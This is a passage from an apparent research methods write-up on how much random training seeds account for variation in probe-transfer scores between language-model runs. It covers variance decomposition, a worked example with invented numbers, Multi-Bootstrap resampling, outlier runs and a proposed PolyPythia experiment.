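The score could be an AUC, and μ is its overall average. Each of the other terms raises or lowers the score, and a study can isolate a term only if it varies what that term depends on.

| Term | What it captures | Design that cannot isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Source seed | Probes from some runs transfer better to every target | All probes come from one run |
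| Target seed | Some runs are easier to read with any transferred probe | All tests use one run |
| Pairing | Two particular runs match unusually well or badly | Only one source or only one target |
| Checkpoint | Transfer changes over the course of training | Only one step |
| Concept | Some concepts transfer better than others | Only one concept |
| Training sample | Luck in the examples used to fit the probe | One fit per source model |
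| Test items | Luck in the examples used to test it | One test set, with no resampling |

The rest of the variation includes interactions, such as a run whose probes transfer well for sentiment but badly for verb tense, and numerical effects, which are probably small. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran the same models at different batch sizes and numerical precisions. The accuracy of probes that read the prompt changed by at most 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 tests.

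The seed's share is then

seed share = [var(source) + var(target) + var(pair)] / total variance

A broader definition would also count the seed's interactions with the concept and with the checkpoint. Researchers should state which definition they use, since a seed that matters for only one concept counts only under the broader one.

With a single source seed, the source's effect is absorbed into μ, and the target and pairing effects can't be separated. Yang and Park used the reverse design, with many sources and one recipient, in an experiment that moved whole representations. They trained one poorly generalizing model to imitate the internal activations of each of 274 others in turn, then fine-tuned it. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with a measure of how well the imitated models generalized, which corresponds to about half the variance (0.70² = 0.49). A different recipient might have ranked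 the 274 models differently.

With a single checkpoint, we can't tell whether a difference between runs is lasting or temporary. Sources of noise can also be impossible to separate. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used three probe seeds, each of which set both the train/test split and the probe's starting weights. The spread between those seeds measures the combined effect of the two, which was what that study needed, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

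### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four seeds form six pairs. For each pair, we align the two models, transfer a probe from each model to the other, and average the two AUCs. We do this for two concepts at three checkpoints, which gives 36 scores.

| Seeds | Sentiment, step 1,000 | Sentiment, step 10,000 | Sentiment, step 143,000 | Tense, step 1,000 | Tense, step 10,000 | Tense, step 143,000 | Mean |
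|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
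| Mean | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Because each score averages both directions, each seed has a single effect that combines its effects as source and as target. The three pairs that include seed 0 average 0.827, which is 0.027 above the overall mean. This difference understates seed 0's effect because the other three seeds are below average as a group. With four seeds, multiplying by 1.5 corrects for this and gives an effect of +0.04. The same calculation gives +0.01 for seed 1, −0.01 for seed 2 and −0.04 for seed 3.

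These effects give a predicted mean of 0.80 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.85 for seeds 0 and 1. The actual mean is 0.86, so the remaining 0.01 is the effect of pairing those two seeds.

To get the shares, we square each term's contribution to every score and add up the squares. The combined seed effects of the six pairs are 0.05, 0.03, 0, 0, −0.03 and −0.05, and their squares sum to 0.0068. Each effect applies to all six columns, so the total for the seeds is 6 × 0.0068 = 0.0408. The squared deviations of all 36 scores from 0.80 sum to 0.1296, so the seeds account for 31% of the variation.

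| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.0408 | 31% |
| Pairing | 0.0024 | 2% |
| Checkpoint | 0.0672 | 52% |
| Concept | 0.0144 | 11% |
| Rest | 0.0048 | 4% |

The seeds' share of the variation depends heavily on which checkpoints the study includes. Leaving out step 1,000 raises it from 31% to 61%, because this removes most of the variation between checkpoints and leaves the differences between seeds unchanged. If we keep only one column, the seeds and pairings account for all the variation, because nothing else varies. A seed share therefore means little without a list of the checkpoints and concepts used to calculate it.

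Shares calculated from small tables also come out above zero by chance. If the 36 scores were pure noise, the seeds would still account for about 9% of the variation on average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) simulated this problem for a panel of four autoencoder designs, three seeds and nine training snapshots. With pure noise, the share credited to the design exceeded 5% in about one in five trials and 10% in about one in fifty.

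### When every raw transfer fails

The seed's share of the variance in transfer scores can be small even when changing the seed reduces a probe to chance. Suppose that the four models' own probes all have an AUC of 0.90, and that all 12 raw transfers between different seeds have an AUC of 0.50. Those 12 scores have no variance to attribute to the seeds, and with a little noise added, the seeds' share would be small or meaningless.

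With the four own-model scores included, every source averages 0.60 over the four targets and every target averages 0.60 over the four sources, so neither the source nor the target has any effect on average. All the variance is in the pairing term, because the scores depend only on whether the source and target are the same run.

In practice, raw transfer AUCs will scatter around 0.50, but in Pythia this scatter should also belong to the pairing term. Pythia's initial weights have a sign symmetry that makes an AUC of 0.70 exactly as likely as one of 0.30. Every source seed therefore averages exactly 0.50 over all possible target seeds, and every target seed averages exactly 0.50 over all possible source seeds. If the seed's share were defined without the pairing term, it would be zero for raw transfer, whatever the models had learned.

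A study should report the average loss from moving a probe to a model trained with a different seed, as well as the seed's share of the variation in transfer, because that share reflects how much the loss varies and not how large it is on average.

### Ten seeds, 45 pairs

Ten seeds give 45 pairs, but only ten independent runs. Each run takes part in nine pairs, so one unusual run shifts nine scores at once. The effect on the overall average follows from the variance model. For n seeds, with both directions averaged, the variance of the mean over all pairs is

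4 · var(seed) / n + 2 · var(pair) / (n(n − 1))

The second term shrinks faster than the first as n grows. If the pairing effects are negligible, ten seeds give a variance of 0.4 · var(seed). Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give 2 · var(seed) / 45, which is one ninth of the correct variance, so the standard error would be a third of its correct value. With five seeds and ten pairs, the standard error would be half its correct value.

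Müller-Eberstein and colleagues plot the angles between seeds with the standard deviation across ten pairs. This standard deviation describes how much the pairs differ, but dividing it by √10 would not give a valid standard error for the mean angle.

Van der Wal and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference run for all nine comparisons, so anything peculiar to that seed affects them all equally. Adding more seeds would not average out this effect, and the spread between the nine comparisons would not reveal it.

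### The Multi-Bootstrap

Resampling seeds to calculate uncertainty avoids treating pairs as independent. Sellam and colleagues released one such method, the Multi-Bootstrap, with the MultiBERTs. It is for scores that involve one model at a time, and it starts from a table of predictions with a row for each test item and a column for each seed.

1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the table, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
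2. Draw as many test items as there are in the table in the same way, and use the same items for every seed.
3. Calculate the score of each drawn seed on the drawn items, and average over the seeds.
4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000). The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty that comes from having limited numbers of both seeds and test items.

The procedure compares two methods by calculating the difference between their averages in each repetition. In a paired design, both methods start from the same pretrained runs, so each repetition uses the same drawn seeds for both, and a run that scores high under both methods cancels out of the difference. In an unpaired design, the runs are unrelated, so the procedure draws seeds separately for each method but still uses the same test items for both. The p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which the difference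 has the wrong sign.

Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on gender bias in coreference, which here means matching pronouns to people. They trained classifiers on frozen MultiBERTs activations and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the classifier's gender associations and US employment statistics. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%.

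The paired test compared the 25 original models with the same models after 50,000 more training steps on text with swapped gender pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). The unpaired test compared the models given this extra training with 25 new ones trained on such text from the start. The new models' average score was 0.064 lower, but p was 0.132, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations 0.053, so ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the result look much stronger.

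The difference between seeds can be larger than the effect under study. Two of the original models, seeds 0 and 1, had average bias scores of 0.368 and 0.571 across the 25 classifiers trained on each. That gap of 0.203 is larger than the drop of 0.162 in the paired test, so a comparison of two unrelated models could have shown either a drop or a rise in bias.

These data also allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation between retrained classifiers comes from the seed. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers per seed, and the averages of five varied by ±0.11 between seeds. When they drew random sets of five from the whole collection, regardless of seed, the averages varied by only ±0.05. If both figures are standard deviations, the pretraining seed accounts for about 96% of the variance between individual classifiers, though because the figures are rounded, the true share could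 be as low as about two thirds. Accuracy hardly varied between the same seeds, so retrained classifiers with similar accuracy can still differ in other ways.

The Multi-Bootstrap needs changes to handle transfer scores, which involve two models. The changes below are derived here, and Sellam and colleagues' proof doesn't cover them. Each repetition should draw one set of seeds and use it for both sources and targets, because a run that is a good source may also be a good target. Each pair's weight is then the number of times one seed was drawn multiplied by the number of times the other was. For the worked example's draw of 0, 0, 1 and 3, the pairs 0–1 and 0–3 count twice and 1–3 counts once, for an average of 0.81. The two copies of seed 0 must not form a pair, because testing a probe on its own model isn't a transfer and would raise the average.

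The probe's training data also adds noise. We can fit several probes per source model on different samples and average their scores within each repetition, as Sellam and colleagues do with repeated fine-tuning runs. Their proof covers scores that are averages over test items, such as accuracy, and they expect the method to work for AUC too.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that resampling only test items holds the trained models fixed, so it does not measure how much the results would change if the models were retrained. That study had several seeds for some training conditions and only one for others, so it pooled the seed variance from the first group and added it to the uncertainty of the second. This is a reasonable fallback when more runs are impractical, but it assumes that all conditions vary equally between seeds.

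### Outlier runs

A few failed runs can dominate an estimate of seed variance. Suppose eight runs score around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and two others score 0.80. The standard deviation over all ten is then about 0.04, and the two low runs account for about 95% of the variance.

The PolyPythias have two such runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy on any of four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Seeds 3 and 4 were the only two of the fifty runs that met this criterion, and the only two with loss spikes. The researchers also grouped checkpoints into five states according to statistics of their weights. The other 410M runs passed through the states in order, while seeds 3 and 4 departed from this order well before their benchmark scores fell and later returned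 to earlier states.

A cutoff of two standard deviations can miss outliers when there is more than one, because they inflate the standard deviation used to detect them. If eight of ten runs had identical scores and the other two were equally far below them, each would be only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. Loss curves provide a check that doesn't depend on the other runs.

The two unstable runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, are in 17 of the 45 pairs, so they could affect more than a third of the transfer scores at that size. When Yang and Park fine-tuned all ten runs at each of two sizes, accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Seeds 3 and 4 could account for some of the wider range at 410 million.

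Whether to include the unstable runs depends on the purpose of the estimate. They belong in an estimate for someone training a new model with this recipe, who faces some risk of a loss spike, but not in an estimate of how much ordinary runs differ. Reporting the seed's share of the variation both with and without them serves both purposes, as long as researchers exclude runs because of their training loss and not their transfer scores.

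### What five MultiBERTs runs can estimate

The five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints are well suited to measuring the effect of the checkpoint, because each run can be compared with itself. Sellam and colleagues used them to test whether models were better after two million training steps than after one million. Average accuracy on MNLI, a large inference benchmark, rose from 0.837 to 0.844 (p < 0.001 in a paired test). On RTE, a smaller benchmark, it rose more, from 0.644 to 0.655, but p was 0.141. Five runs can therefore be enough to detect a change of less than one percentage point, if the benchmark measures accuracy precisely and the change is similar in every run.

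Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the variance between seeds. If seed effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five seeds, 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and 0.8 to 1.4 times with 25. With five seeds, the seed's share of the variance is even more uncertain because it depends on squared deviations. Resampling doesn't solve this, and with five seeds the bootstrap's standard error for an average is also about 11% too small.

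Five runs can also miss rare failures. If 4% of runs fail, as in the PolyPythias, a set of five has an 82% chance of including no failures. The full set of 25 final MultiBERTs would give a much better estimate of seed variance, but only at the last step, so it can't show whether differences between seeds grow or shrink during training.

### An experiment that would measure the share

The PolyPythias already contain the models needed to measure the seed's share of the variation. The 160-million-parameter size is a good choice because it has ten complete runs and no outliers. The experiment would use five checkpoints from each run, at steps 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 143,000. It would also use four concepts with two values each, such as positive or negative sentiment, past or present tense, noun or verb, and person or place name.

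At one middle layer, the experimenter would compute each concept's direction as a difference of means, once for each of two separate samples of labelled text. This method has no fitting seed, and its directions rotate exactly with the activations. Testing every direction on every other seed at the same training step gives 3,600 raw scores (90 source-and-target pairs, five steps, four concepts and two samples). Repeating the transfers after a Procrustes rotation gives another 3,600. The experimenter should fit the rotations on unlabelled text that appears in neither the training nor the test data.

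Moving the same directions between checkpoints of one run adds 1,600 scores, again both raw and aligned. These scores would show whether a probe loses more from further training, such as from step 10,000 to step 40,000, or from a change of seed. The experiment also needs two baselines: each direction's score on its own model and its score after a rotation fitted to mismatched texts.

This analysis requires running text through 50 small models and fitting 325 rotations, but no new training. It would report the average loss from each kind of transfer, then the seed's share of the variation with and without interactions. Intervals would come from resampling seeds and test items together. Two extensions would test how general the result is. The 25 final MultiBERTs would give 600 source-and-target pairs in a different architecture, and the 410M PolyPythias would show how much the share changes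 when seeds 3 and 4 are included.
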